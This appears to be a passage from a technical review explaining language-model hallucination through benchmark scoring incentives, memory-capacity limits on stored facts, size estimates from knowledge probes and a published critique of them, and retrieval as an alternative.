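Further training can greatly affect how often a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models about very obscure facts. Of the questions each model did not get right, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer to 98–99 per cent, while small versions of GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to only 3–4 per cent and declined to answer the rest.

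Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage models from abstaining. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a stranger's birthday earns 0.003 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose including a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 50 per cent sure loses 4 points on average by answering, and one that is 95 per cent sure gains half a point. Their evidence is the survey of benchmarks and a proof that guessing maximises the usual score. Experiments would be needed to establish whether different scoring reduces false answers in trained models.

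### A memory too small for its facts

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that a model can also accept false statements because it has too little memory. They drop the calibration assumption and count every statement outside the training set as false. The model could in principle make no errors, since it only has to recognise the statements it was trained on.

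Suppose that it accepts a share a of the true statements and a share b of the false ones. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones, the memory needed is at least

bits per fact = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's verdicts on true statements differ from its verdicts on false ones. When the model accepts every true statement, the result is the limit from the work on rules and facts, one false claim in 2^b for a model with b bits per fact.

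| True statements accepted | 1% of false ones accepted | 0.01% of false ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.6 bits | 13.3 bits |
| 90% | 5.5 bits | 11.5 bits |
| 50% | 2.3 bits | 5.6 bits |

As the share of false statements accepted approaches zero, the memory needed grows without limit, unless the model rejects everything.

The result also covers models that give a probability instead of a true-or-false answer, under the logarithmic loss that language models usually minimise. Guo and Li prove that the best use of limited memory is to give every true statement the same high score, most false statements a score of zero, and the remaining false statements the same score as the true ones. With three bits per fact, a model could rule out seven-eighths of the wrong extensions for Haddad, but about 1,250 would get the same score as 5128, so no confidence threshold could separate them from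 it. A model could refuse to answer when many candidates have equal scores, but it would then also withhold the extension it partly remembers.

To test this, Guo and Li trained small transformers to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings, treated as true, from all other such strings, treated as false. As predicted, some false strings scored as high as the true ones. The models used about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for the error rates they reached. When training put more weight on recognising the true strings, the share of false strings with high scores rose sharply. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion parameters on 10,000 13-digit numbers, either invented or taken from real books. This model used 14–22 per cent more information than the minimum. Both experiments tested whether models recognise statements, which is simpler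 than answering open questions.

### How much memory is left for facts

*Physics of Language Models* reports a capacity of roughly 2 bits per parameter, which would give a model with billions of parameters room for a very large number of facts. Guo and Li argue that the capacity for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, because weight decay, early stopping and other regularisers limit how much a model retains about its training data, and because facts compete for space with grammar, reasoning and other structured knowledge. Facts compete with rules in a similar way in the analysis by Xu and colleagues. Structured knowledge takes priority because learning a grammatical pattern reduces the training loss on millions of sentences, while learning a birthday reduces it only on the few that mention it.

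The fine-tuned model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, though low-rank fine-tuning restricts what those parameters can do. Guo and Li also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025) with 400,000 fictional profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters was right about only 40 per cent of the people who appeared four times in training, and a model with 7.2 million parameters invented almost all of its answers about them.

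This second result may be due more to training than to the model's capacity. If each profile takes about 48 bits, like the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li, all 400,000 take about 19 million bits, or 4 per cent of what the larger model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. Each fact appeared four times, which was probably too few for the model to store it. By Guo and Li's definition the budget is still small, because they count the information that training actually stores, but more repetition might raise it without a larger model.

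### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If a model cannot infer obscure facts and can store only a few bits per parameter, the number of such facts it knows sets a lower limit on its size. Li used this idea to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it. The first version of the study, from April 2026, used 1,400 questions on subjects such as the founding years of museums and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li sorted the questions into seven equal tiers of difficulty, based on which of six reference models, the smallest with 0.5 billion parameters, could answer them.

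The revised version uses 1,311 of the questions and 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rises by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and size explains 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Li uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The 90 per cent interval runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by the same factor.

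The design partly determines the slope. The open reference models range from 0.5 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. The largest covers four more of the seven tiers than the smallest, a gain of 57 points, or about 17 points per order of magnitude. The more informative finding is that other models of similar size usually score about the same.

Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan checked the April version in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found two serious problems. The scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This hid many wrong guesses by small models. About 9 per cent of the questions were also ambiguous or had incorrect answers, for example because several researchers shared a name. After both corrections, one extra point of accuracy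 implied about 9 per cent more parameters instead of 17 per cent, and the size estimates for the largest models fell sharply.

| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li, April version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29.0 trillion |
| Sturgeon and Chan's corrections | 1.5 trillion | 0.3–8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models and, in the revision, dropped the penalty for wrong answers. Sturgeon and Chan do not trust their own figure either, and present it as evidence of how sensitive the method is.

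Several other things affect the estimates:

- **Training data.** The method assumes that models have read similar text. What matters is how often the text states the particular fact. For the best-known entities, models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right founding year only 47 per cent of the time.
- **Refusals.** Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in one of the harder tiers it refused 85 per cent of the questions, compared with 15 per cent. On Li's line, that gap corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size.
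- **Repeated exposure.** Models of the same size store more if they see each fact more often in training, as in the biography experiments.
- **Distillation.** Readers of the critique asked whether a small model trained on a larger one's outputs would appear too large. Others replied that distillation cannot raise a model's capacity, so it should have the same effect as training the small model for longer. Neither side had tested this.

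The estimates above 1 trillion parameters also rest on very few open models of that size.

A separate finding, that models of a fixed size have gained little or nothing on Li's scores over time, has held up better. On reasoning tests, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score has halved about every 3.5 months. If Li's scores followed the same trend, models of a fixed size would gain 1.29 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Sturgeon and Chan reached the same conclusion under several analyses of the April data. This supports the view that obscure facts cannot be compressed into fewer parameters, although a gain at the top of the interval would add about 4 points a year, as much as making a model 1.8 times larger.

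### Looking facts up instead

A model can also search a database or a collection of documents when it answers a question, which researchers call retrieval, so the facts don't have to fit in its weights. The 15 million nine-digit numbers that would fill the smallest GPT-2 take up about 56 megabytes in a file, not counting the names that go with them, while the model's weights take up about 500 megabytes at 32 bits each. A database search can also return no entry for a name, which avoids the false positives that Guo and Li derive for a small memory.

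The system as a whole still has to memorise. If someone deletes Haddad's record, the system can no longer give the extension, so the label's memorisation value is as high as if the model had stored it in its weights. Feldman's theorem also applies to a learner that keeps its training set in a file.

Retrieval also cannot supply facts that are missing from the database. Kalai and Vempala recommend consulting a database even if it contains only the training text, because it helps with facts that the model has seen but not retained. To reduce errors on unseen facts, the database has to contain more than the training text.

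Experimental evidence favours retrieval for rare facts. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which language models were unreliable on less popular facts and retrieval helped with those the models could not recall. Kalai and colleagues cite several other studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations. They add that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, since a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards an invented answer when the search finds nothing.
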